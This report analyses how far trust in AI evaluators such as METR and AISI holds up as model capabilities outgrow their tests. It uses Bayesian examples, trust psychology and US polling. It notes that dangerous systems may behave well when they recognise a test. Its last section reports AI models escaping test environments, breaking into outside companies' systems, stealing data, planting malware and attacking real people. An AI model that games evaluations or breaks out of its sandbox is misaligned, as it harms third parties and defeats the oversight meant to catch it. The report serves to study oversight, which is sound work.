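In the earlier example of a test that stopped detecting unsound systems, a fifth of all systems were unsound. Bayes' rule shows what happens when dangerous systems are rarer. Suppose that 5% of AI systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous, given that it has passed, is the share of all systems that are dangerous and pass divided by the share that pass:

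(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.860 ≈ 0.6%

Before the test the risk was 5%, so a pass cuts it to about a ninth of what it was. Now suppose that a capability shift lowers the share of dangerous systems that the test catches to 30%, while safe systems do as well as before:

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.035 / 0.890 ≈ 3.9%

A certified system is now almost seven times as likely to be dangerous, although its certificate is worded the same. The table gives the results for 1,000 systems and includes a test that is no better than chance.

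| Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 45 | 855 | 5.0% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and safe systems equally often, so a pass carries no information and the risk stays at 5%. If dangerous systems were better than safe ones at recognising the test and behaving well in it, through evaluation awareness, the test might flag fewer than 10% of them, and a pass would then slightly raise the estimated risk.

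The certifying body would have trouble noticing the change from its own records, because the overall pass rate rises only from 86% to 89%. The body would need about 1,900 checks from before the shift and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. No evaluator tests that many leading models, so the first sign of trouble is more likely to be an incident.

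The example also assumes that the share of dangerous systems stays at 5%, which is optimistic if the shift gives systems new ways to do harm. If that share doubled to 10% and the test caught only 30% of them, a system that passed would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous. All these percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because an evaluator can measure how many dangerous systems its test catches only if it has systems it already knows are dangerous.

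### Writing harder tests

Evaluators can argue that they can fix the problem themselves by writing harder tests and saying plainly what the current ones can't measure, both of which METR has done.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Its estimates became more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But by March, Mythos Preview was already at the ceiling of the new set. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

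When METR changed its test, the results for models it had already tested changed too. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR could publish the old and new figures side by side, but a body that had issued certificates based on the old figures would have to decide whether those certificates were still valid.

Longer tasks are also expensive. An evaluator who timed two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Meanwhile, models' horizons have doubled roughly every four months since 2023, by METR's revised estimate. If that continues, models will outgrow a test that can measure up to four times the best current horizon in eight months. If the test takes six months to build, it will be useful for only two.

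In November, METR added tasks that extended its range again. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed. METR is also trying a method that doesn't depend on the model failing. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later model. They had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. Participants with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The score is the program's running time, so the task has no pass mark that every model eventually reaches. But the pilot covered only one task and didn't show whether either model was safe.

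Stating a test's limits mainly helps professional readers such as insurers, who can give less weight to METR's results above 16 hours. *MIT Technology Review* found that people often misread even METR's original chart. Admitting that a test can't rule out a danger also doesn't give an evaluator grounds for clearing the model.

Harder tests have so far restored some of the measurement range that METR lost, for months at a time. They do not ensure that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, and their results do not cover versions that nobody examined. They may also add to the delay, because longer tasks take longer to prepare and run.

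## How should people revise trust after a surprise, and how do they?

When a certifier's tests fall behind the systems it checks, the people who rely on it have to decide how much weight to still give its past record. Probability theory implies that they should trust it less immediately, before anything has gone wrong. But psychologists who study trust have found that people's trust depends mainly on vivid events and what they already believed.

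### A track record as evidence

Suppose a certifier has given 20 verdicts and all of them were sound. An observer wants to know its reliability, meaning the chance that its next verdict will be sound. A perfect record doesn't prove that its reliability is 100%, since a certifier that is right nine times out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

The Beta distribution is a standard way to handle this uncertainty. It is a curve over all possible reliabilities from 0 to 1, and its height shows how plausible each one is. An observer who knows nothing starts with a flat curve (a uniform prior). Each sound verdict multiplies the height of the curve at reliability p by p, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. Sound verdicts therefore push the curve towards 1 and failures push it towards 0. After a sound verdicts and b failures, the average of the curve is

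expected reliability = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used this formula to rate traders on online marketplaces. It gives 1/2 when there is no record, and 21/22, or about 95%, for the certifier with 20 sound verdicts and no failures.

Now suppose that a capability shift makes only a fifth of that record relevant to the new systems. The certifier then has the equivalent of four sound verdicts, so its expected reliability is 5/6, or about 83%, even though it hasn't made a mistake. One failure would lower that to 5/7, or about 71%. If the full record still counted, the same failure would leave it at 21/23, or about 91%.

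| | Record counts in full | A fifth of it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability before any failure | 95% | 83% |
| Chance that reliability is really below 80% | 1% | 33% |
| Expected reliability after one failure | 91% | 71% |
| Chance that reliability is really below 80% after that failure | 5% | 66% |
| Further sound verdicts needed to return to 95% | 21 | 37 |

Some loss of trust after a capability shift is therefore warranted even if the observer has learned nothing bad about the certifier, because the observer has less evidence about how it will perform on the new systems. Trust also becomes more fragile, since a single failure now lowers it by 12 percentage points instead of 4.

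Real certifiers are harder to score than this because people rarely learn that a verdict was sound, only that no incident has followed so far. The formula also treats failures as independent. If a test misses a dangerous ability in one new model, it will probably miss it in similar ones, so the first failure after a shift may deserve more weight than the formula gives it. A good record can also hide bad intentions. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably.

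### How much of the old record still counts?

The result in this example depends heavily on the figure of one fifth, and an observer would need some basis for choosing it. Jøsang and Ismail give old feedback less weight through a "forgetting factor", which users set according to how quickly they expect the rated party to change. If each new verdict cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a record of any length never counts for more than ten verdicts at full weight.

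ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how much trust estimates depend on the rate at which old outcomes are discounted. After five successes and no failures, the ordinary formula gives an 86% chance that the next outcome will be a success. An observer who halves the weight of old outcomes at each step would put it at 75%. One failure then lowers the first estimate to 75% and the second to just under 50%. ElSalamouny and colleagues add that discounting is a mistake if reliability hasn't changed, and that the literature offered no basis for deciding how much to discount.

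Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, has since derived one. For an observer who wants to predict new outcomes as accurately as possible, the best weight for an old record of N yes-or-no outcomes is roughly

weight = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the old odds differ from the new ones. If reliability hasn't changed, D is zero and the record keeps its full weight. If reliability has fallen from 95% to 80%, D is about 0.094, and a record of 20 verdicts gets a weight of 0.21, close to the fifth assumed above. A fall to 90% would justify a weight of about 0.6.

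The formula also limits how much an old record can count. After a fall from 95% to 80%, thousands of old verdicts count for only about as much as five new ones. A long-established certifier then deserves hardly more trust on the new systems than one with a record of 20 verdicts.

An observer who already knew that reliability had fallen to 80% would not need to discount old verdicts. Other observers need only a rough guess at the right weight, because Reznik finds that doubling the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse. He also finds that one fixed discount is enough after a single change, since new verdicts gradually outweigh the old. If conditions keep changing, observers have to keep discounting recent verdicts too. AI seems closer to this second case, because a certifier may face another shift before it has built up a record on the systems produced by the last one.

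### Why bad news weighs more

Few people keep a tally of a certifier's verdicts. The best-known account of how they revise trust in practice is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic showed about 100 people 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant, such as reports that its record keeping was good or that it was poor, and asked whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. According to the archive entry for the data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the plant was fictitious and participants rated each item as though it were the only one.

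Eiser and White (2006) report a reanalysis of these ratings in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad items lowered trust by 4.73 on average, while good items raised it by 3.07.

Slovic attributed the asymmetry partly to the events themselves. Bad news usually concerns a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely hardly counts as an event. People also pay more attention to bad news than to good. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, and did not attribute public distrust to ignorance or irrationality. *Trust and Risk Communication in High‐Risk Organizations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008), a later survey experiment with 393 student nurses, supports the asymmetry in another setting. Openness about risks at work raised the students' trust in risk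 management by less than a lack of openness lowered it.

Among the individual items in the reanalysis of Slovic's study, falsified records lowered trust the most, and a local board with the authority to close the plant raised it the most. Of the 26 items of good news, an on-site government inspector ranked sixth, and news that the plant followed regulations ranked second to last. If people think about AI in the same way, a statement that a developer complies with the rules will reassure them much less than an overseer who can stop the developer, as Knowles and Richards would expect.

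The asymmetry is partly reasonable. For the certifier with 20 sound verdicts, one more raises its expected reliability by 0.2 percentage points, while one failure lowers it by about 4. But when a body has a bad record, a success is more surprising than a failure and should change the estimate more. People who already think poorly of nuclear managers should therefore learn more from good news about them than from bad, yet researchers have found the opposite.

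### What people believed beforehand

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry at the outset trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, people with little trust also found bad news more informative than good news.

Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants read about the same kinds of event, six good and six bad, in either the nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry. Participants viewed the pharmaceutical industry more favourably. Bad events affected trust more than good events did in the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true in the pharmaceutical industry. Slovic's result may therefore be partly due to his choice of an unpopular technology.

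People with settled views seem to protect them. This can be reasonable, since someone with good reason to trust an organisation also has reason to doubt a report that it has failed. But it can also mean that a disaster barely changes opinion. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well.

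The asymmetry still holds among people without firm opinions. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those clearly for or against it interpreted events to fit their views, while bad news influenced those in the middle more than good news did.

### Which failures do the most damage?

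The effect on trust also depends on whether the news concerns a policy, which covers many occasions, or a single event. In a small experiment by Eiser and White with 36 people, a good policy at a nuclear plant raised trust by an average of 1.69 on a scale from −3 to +3, while a good event raised it by only 0.83. Bad policies and bad events lowered it by similar amounts, 1.68 and 1.55. An evaluator would presumably gain more trust from a known practice of publishing unfavourable results than from catching one serious flaw.

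Eiser and White also compared four outcomes of a judgement about danger at a nuclear plant. Managers could correctly identify a danger, see one that did not exist, correctly judge that all was well, or miss a danger. Participants read about each outcome twice, once with managers who told the public and once with managers who did not. Trust fell most when managers missed a danger and kept quiet about it. It fell much less when they admitted having ignored signs of corrosion that led to a toxic release. Trust rose when managers warned the public of a danger that turned out not to exist, and it rose more than when the danger was real. Overall, whether managers had been right made no reliable difference to trust.

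A false pass from an AI certifier corresponds to a missed danger, and an unfounded warning to a false alarm. If the public reacts as these participants did, a certifier can gain trust by being cautious and open even when its tests are poor. This would encourage candour but make trust less warranted, because trust would depend more on the certifier's attitude than on its accuracy. The results were preliminary, and each participant judged single incidents. Eiser and White doubt that people would tolerate a series of false alarms.

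In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants rated an adviser who made errors lower on integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. People who see a certifier fail because its tests are out of date may likewise conclude that it was dishonest or uncaring.

### When an event suggests that nobody understands the hazard

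Some minor accidents cause enormous alarm, while smoking and indoor radon, which do far more harm, cause relatively little. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, using an idea from communications theory. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on information about an event, each strengthening some parts of the message and weakening others. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts and dramatic reports tend to increase concern. People then interpret what they hear through their own values and social groups, and their reactions have further effects, such as lost sales, new rules or lower trust in institutions.

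These effects can spread well beyond the organisation at fault. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French makers of the cheese at first welcomed their rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made the cheese.

How far an event's effects spread depends partly on its "signal value", meaning what people think it reveals about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because trains are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that experts do not understand or cannot control the hazard. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and reduced operation of reactors around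 the world.

Kasperson and colleagues list other events that may carry such a signal. A scientific dispute over a study can suggest that the experts do not understand the risk. If a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something. Even a reassuring statement that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with others may suggest that officials don't care about the people it harms.

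This is more a framework than a tested theory, and its originators were unsure whether it would ever predict particular public reactions. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, used records of 128 hazard events and found that social processes substantially shaped their impact, in ways that varied systematically with the type of risk. Kasperson (2012) later wrote that events people dread or poorly understand are the most likely to affect unrelated technologies and institutions. But the framework allows for both amplification and attenuation, so almost any reaction can be made to fit it afterwards.

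### What the theories predict for AI certifiers

Most of this research is about people who manage a hazard, not outside bodies that vouch for them, so applying it to AI certifiers involves some guesswork. The public might blame a certifier less than the developer whose system it passed, or more, because the certifier failed at its only job.

The theories disagree about when trust will fall. The Beta calculation implies that it should fall as soon as the capability shift makes part of the certifier's record irrelevant. Slovic's account gives no reason to expect a fall at that point, because a more capable model is not bad news about the certifier. People would go on trusting the certifier as before, then lose trust sharply after its first visible failure. Until then, in the worked example, they would rely on it as if it were 95% reliable when the evidence supported 83%. On the amplification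 account, trust could fall without any failure by the certifier, if an event elsewhere persuaded people that nobody understands AI. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 is the kind of event that could do this, because what it suggested about control over AI was more alarming than the damage it caused.

They also have conflicting implications for candour. When METR called its measurements above 16 hours unstable, it showed the kind of openness that Eiser and White's participants rewarded. Yet an expert's admission that the test has reached its limit is also a strong signal that the experts do not understand the hazard. People could therefore think better of METR and worse of the whole effort to keep AI under control. An evaluator's honesty would then do little harm to its own reputation, but it might reduce trust in less candid bodies.

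There is more agreement that one failure lowers trust in similar people or systems. Eiser and White found that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less. People may generalise even more readily about AI. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 684 people to read about an assistant, described as either an AI or a human, who behaved normally or deliberately sabotaged colleagues' work. Sabotage by the AI assistant lowered participants' moral opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by the human assistant did not lower their moral opinion of humans in general. A certifier that correctly passed one model could therefore lose trust when a different model, which it never examined, misbehaves.

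Reactions should vary with people's prior attitudes. Most people have probably never heard of the organisations that evaluate AI, so they are closest to Poortinga and Pidgeon's undecided group, and bad news should affect them strongly. But many have views about AI itself. A failed certificate would confirm what sceptics already thought, while enthusiasts might dismiss it as an exception. Average trust could then change only slightly even as sceptics and enthusiasts grew further apart.

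Slovic's account implies that trust recovers slowly, but it has sometimes recovered quickly. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, which draws on Eurobarometer surveys, reports that British trust in the people managing biotechnology's risks fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, and then rose sharply by 2002. Such a rapid recovery could be premature for an AI certifier. After a capability shift and one failure, the certifier in the worked example needs 37 sound verdicts in a row to regain an expected reliability of 95%. If it examined ten leading models a year, that would take almost four years, and another capability shift in that time would make many of the new verdicts irrelevant too.

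## Have surveys found trust in AI oversight falling?

Surveys have found that Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate AI, and slightly less in 2026 than in 2024. But most of the underlying shift in opinion followed a change of president, and polls from before and after the AI incidents of summer 2026 differ very little. The questions asked in more than one survey are about governments, companies or AI itself, so the answers don't show whether trust in evaluators and standards bodies has fallen.

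### Two parties moving in opposite directions

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The five-point rise is probably real, because chance could explain a difference of only up to about 2.6 points if the 2024 sample was about as large and weighting doubled the variance.

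Other pollsters have found similar levels of doubt. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a Fox News poll from early 2026 in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In June, CBS News found that majorities across age groups and education levels did not expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

The low level of confidence is well established, but the trend is harder to interpret. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) breaks down the 2024 and 2026 results by party. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government on AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.)

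Confidence rose among Republicans between the two surveys, after Donald Trump had replaced the Democrat Joe Biden as president. Republicans and Democrats saw the same advances in AI over that period, so if those advances had been the main cause, confidence should have fallen in both parties.

A rough calculation can separate the change in distrust common to both parties (c) from the change due to the new president (p), if we assume that he raised distrust among Democrats by as much as he lowered it among Republicans. Then c + p = 20 for Democrats and c − p = −9 for Republicans. This gives 14.5 points for p and 5.5 for c, so the partisan effect is more than twice as large as the common one.

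Even those 5.5 points may be unrelated to AI's capabilities. Democrats may have reacted more strongly to losing the presidency than Republicans did to winning it. Americans have also come to distrust their government more in general. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that public trust in information from the federal government has declined since 2024 on a range of major issues.

By comparison, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. It fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, so the same calculation gives a change shared by both parties of about zero. If advances in AI had weakened confidence in everyone responsible for it, the share with little or no confidence in companies should have risen too.

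The partisan gap in confidence in AI itself has also reversed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Since late 2024, the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure stayed at about 46%. The survey used quotas to sample online volunteers, so an ordinary margin of error does not apply, but its match with Pew's pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

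Partisan answers can still be reactions to policy. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, so Democrats who want stricter rules have reason to expect less from his government. But 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey also wanted AI strictly regulated, and Republicans in Pew's survey had still become more confident in the government.

Trump's ratings suggest that many people judge his handling of AI much as they judge the rest of his performance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 67% of adults disapproved of his performance on AI in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In August, Ipsos (2026) found that 65% disapproved of his overall performance, and disapproval on individual issues ranged from 54% on crime to 72% on inflation.

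### Changes under the same president

Trump was president from late January 2025 through 2026, so comparisons within that period are less exposed to this problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. The margin on a change between two such polls is about 1.4 times as large, or a little over 4 points for answers near 70%, so the 5-point rise only just exceeds it.

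Views of the people in charge of AI development changed more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's trend data, the share of Americans who believed that these people did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who said they didn't know enough fell from 54% to 46%. The share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Many Americans apparently formed an opinion for the first time, and it was unfavourable. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is doubt about developers' benevolence rather than their ability, and it does not concern their overseers.

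Unlike most polls, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) re-interviews the same people, so it can measure how individuals change their minds. It interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. In the full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for this change ran from −2.1 to +7.2 points, so opinion may not have changed. Among the people interviewed twice, the share rose by 3.4 points, and the interval still included zero.

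In the same panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. A shift of that size in views about regulation would have been visible.

Gallup and Bentley University survey how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In May 2025, 31% trusted them "a lot" or "some", up from 21% in 2023 (Gallup, 2025). The figure fell to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). If the 2026 sample was about as large as the 3,007 people in 2025, that drop is slightly more than chance would normally produce. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Republicans remained the most trusting party, but their trust also fell, from 41% to 35%, even though a Republican was president in both years.

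The Gallup figures therefore show a decline that a change of president can't explain. They also fit poorly with any simple theory that better AI reduces trust, because trust in businesses rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025, while AI was improving quickly.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Kasperson and colleagues' account suggests that the incidents in which AI models escaped from company tests could have caused a sudden fall in trust. But the pollsters with results from both before and after the summer asked about AI's effects, not about its overseers.

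In April 2025, 44% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share rose to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second release under that title.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The August figure probably comes from the Ipsos poll of 1,215 people mentioned above, which had a margin of 2.9 points. If so, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points. The 3-point rise is weak evidence of a reaction.

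The table compares these changes with the largest difference that chance would usually produce. These limits assume that the two samples in each pair were about the same size. The limits for Pew and Gallup also assume that weighting doubled the variance.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later | Change | Limit of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) | +5 | about 3 |
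| Pew Research Center: little or no confidence in companies on AI | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026) | 0 | about 3 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: government not doing enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 | about 4 |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | −4 | about 3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 | about 5 |
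| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI does more harm than good | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | about 5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | about 4 |

Only the last two rows compare opinion over the summer or its final weeks, and neither change is larger than the noise. Annenberg's interviews ended on 19 July and Semafor covered Gallup's results in late July, so both surveys were too early to capture much of a reaction.

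Comparing different pollsters' results to fill the gaps can suggest trends that don't exist. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll, also by Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society, compared with 39% in the September poll. About half of September respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everyone in October chose between "good" and "bad", so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that opinion worsened sharply within weeks.

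The share of people who said AI development was moving too quickly was fairly steady across polls, despite similar differences in wording. It was six in ten in the early Fox News poll, 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll.

The incidents may have had little effect because many people were already worried, as with opinion on nuclear power after Chernobyl. Pollsters may have missed a brief reaction between surveys. People could also have lost trust in certifiers without changing their minds about AI in general, and none of these questions would have detected that loss.

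### Wanting oversight without trusting anyone to provide it

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 60% of respondents must have given both answers (86 + 74 − 100).

The two results fit together, since people who distrust a company have good reason to want someone else to check it. But the question did not name a standards body or specify who would check compliance, so people who imagined a federal agency and people who imagined a committee of engineers could both have agreed. The 86% is strong evidence that people want oversight, but it hardly shows whether they trust the overseers.

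Polls about the government show the gap between demand for regulation and trust in the regulator more directly. In early 2026, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac), and 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively (Pew). If both samples represent the same adult population, at least 41% held both views.

Support for oversight falls when pollsters mention its drawbacks, but most respondents still favor it. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AIPI, gave 1,007 likely voters arguments for and against each proposal in June 2026. Government safety testing of AI models had 59% support, and a formal safety review before release had 65%, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Support for the formal review was similar among Democrats (64%) and Republicans (66%). When AIPI asked who should set the standards and evaluate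 compliance, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies.

This demand also predates the summer. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety in August 2025. In May 2026, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) found that 77% of 1,002 registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They also wanted the technology industry to share the job. While 54% gave a great deal of responsibility to the industry and 51% to the federal government, the gap is too small to mean much with a margin of error of 3 points.

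In a survey by the policy group Fathom (2025), 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI effectively, while 35% trusted the federal government. Other questions about the industry get much less favourable answers. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only 9% of 1,690 adults thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were designed primarily to protect the public. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since Fathom asked about technology companies, Quinnipiac about the leaders of AI companies and Verasight about motives. Wording could matter at least as much in questions about evaluators, which the public knows less well.

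### Outside the United States

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that the United States was the most studied country, covered by 28% of them. Germany came next with just under 10%, and only about one study in ten compared countries.

In other democracies, opinion on AI appears to follow party lines less closely than in the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a poll that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people each in Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Canada and the United States, with a margin of error of 2.2 points per country. Between 45% and 51% wanted to pause development of more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue. Supporters of different parties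 were often wary of rapid development, especially in Europe and Canada, while political differences were more noticeable in the United States.

If that is right, a fall in trust in European overseers might be easier to connect with AI itself than a fall in the United States. But this poll measured support for a pause at one moment, and it did not measure people's trust in their own regulators. Support for a pause may not indicate such trust, because in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, confidence in one's own government did not predict support for regulating AI.

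Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* concludes from its fifth annual survey, of 32 countries in 2026, that opinions about AI are not changing as fast as the technology. This fits the American results.

### The missing question about evaluators

None of the repeated questions above names METR, AISI, ISO or any other evaluator or standards body. The closest substitute is Fathom's finding that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, with similar levels in both parties. Gallup also found majority support in 2025 for having independent experts test AI.

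These results suggest that evaluators start with some goodwill, perhaps more than the federal government has. But "independent experts" is a flattering description, because it leaves out that the developer may have chosen the expert, provided the office and approved what the expert could publish. People might answer differently if they knew this or had heard that the expert's tests no longer worked on the newest models.

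Loose use of the word "trust" also makes survey results harder to interpret. Biały and colleagues found that the word appeared more than 100 times in the average paper they reviewed, although only about a tenth of the papers specifically studied trust. It could refer to the reliability of a system, to its developer or to the institutions around it. They also note that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. A fall in "trust in AI" might therefore be a fall in trust in the government that regulates it, or the reverse.

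### A survey that could separate the causes

Researchers could measure trust better by asking the same people the same questions several times a year about named bodies, such as METR, AISI, a standards body, a government department and an AI company. They would first ask whether people had heard of each one and allow "don't know" as an answer. Including a made-up evaluator would show how many people rate any official-sounding name. Separate questions would cover whether people wanted more oversight and whether they would rely on a particular body's verdict without checking it.

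The survey would also need to include overseers that have nothing to do with AI, such as those for medicines and aircraft. If people were losing trust in institutions generally, these ratings would fall together with the ratings of AI overseers. A partisan effect would show up as opposite movements in the two parties, mainly for government bodies, and would reverse when the presidency changed hands. An effect of AI capability should lower trust in AI overseers in both parties while leaving trust in the others unchanged. The simplest estimate of it is

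capability effect = change in trust in AI overseers − change in trust in other overseers

with each change averaged over the two parties.

Even this difference could reflect an AI scandal rather than greater capability, so the survey should include an experiment that randomly assigns people to four groups. The first group would read about a large advance in AI, with no mention of anything going wrong. The second would read that an evaluator had wrongly cleared an ordinary system. The third would read about both, and the fourth about neither. If trust fell in the first group, people would be discounting the evaluator's record, as they should under the Beta calculation. If it fell only in the groups that read about the error, their behavior would fit Slovic's account better.

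The timing of interviews could provide another test. Annenberg interviewed one group in late June and another in July. A pollster who randomly assigned people to such groups could compare answers given just before a major model release with answers given just after it.

Judging by the precision of Annenberg's results, a survey like this would need about 6,500 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change if each round questioned different people. Questioning the same people twice would reduce this to about 3,900, but people who are asked about METR may look it up and stop being typical of the public. Adding a smaller group of new respondents to each round would show whether this was happening.

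## What happened to independent evaluators in 2026?

AI companies, officials and journalists had to decide how much to rely on METR and AISI in 2026, though pollsters did not ask the public about either body. During the summer it emerged that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during testing. Developers and the White House responded by promising outside evaluators a larger role, and critics asked whether the evaluators were competent and independent enough for it.

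### Break-ins during testing

The first case to become public was the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic then searched its own records. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic found its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time.

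Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of these break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them. This slightly overstates the case, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. Freedman also has a stake, because he runs Fathom, which helped draft a bill in Congress that would license organisations to check AI companies. But the argument holds for Anthropic's three cases, which Anthropic itself had missed.

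Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed one such case that Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models, had found. On the same day, AISI announced that models had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests.

### AISI's own incident

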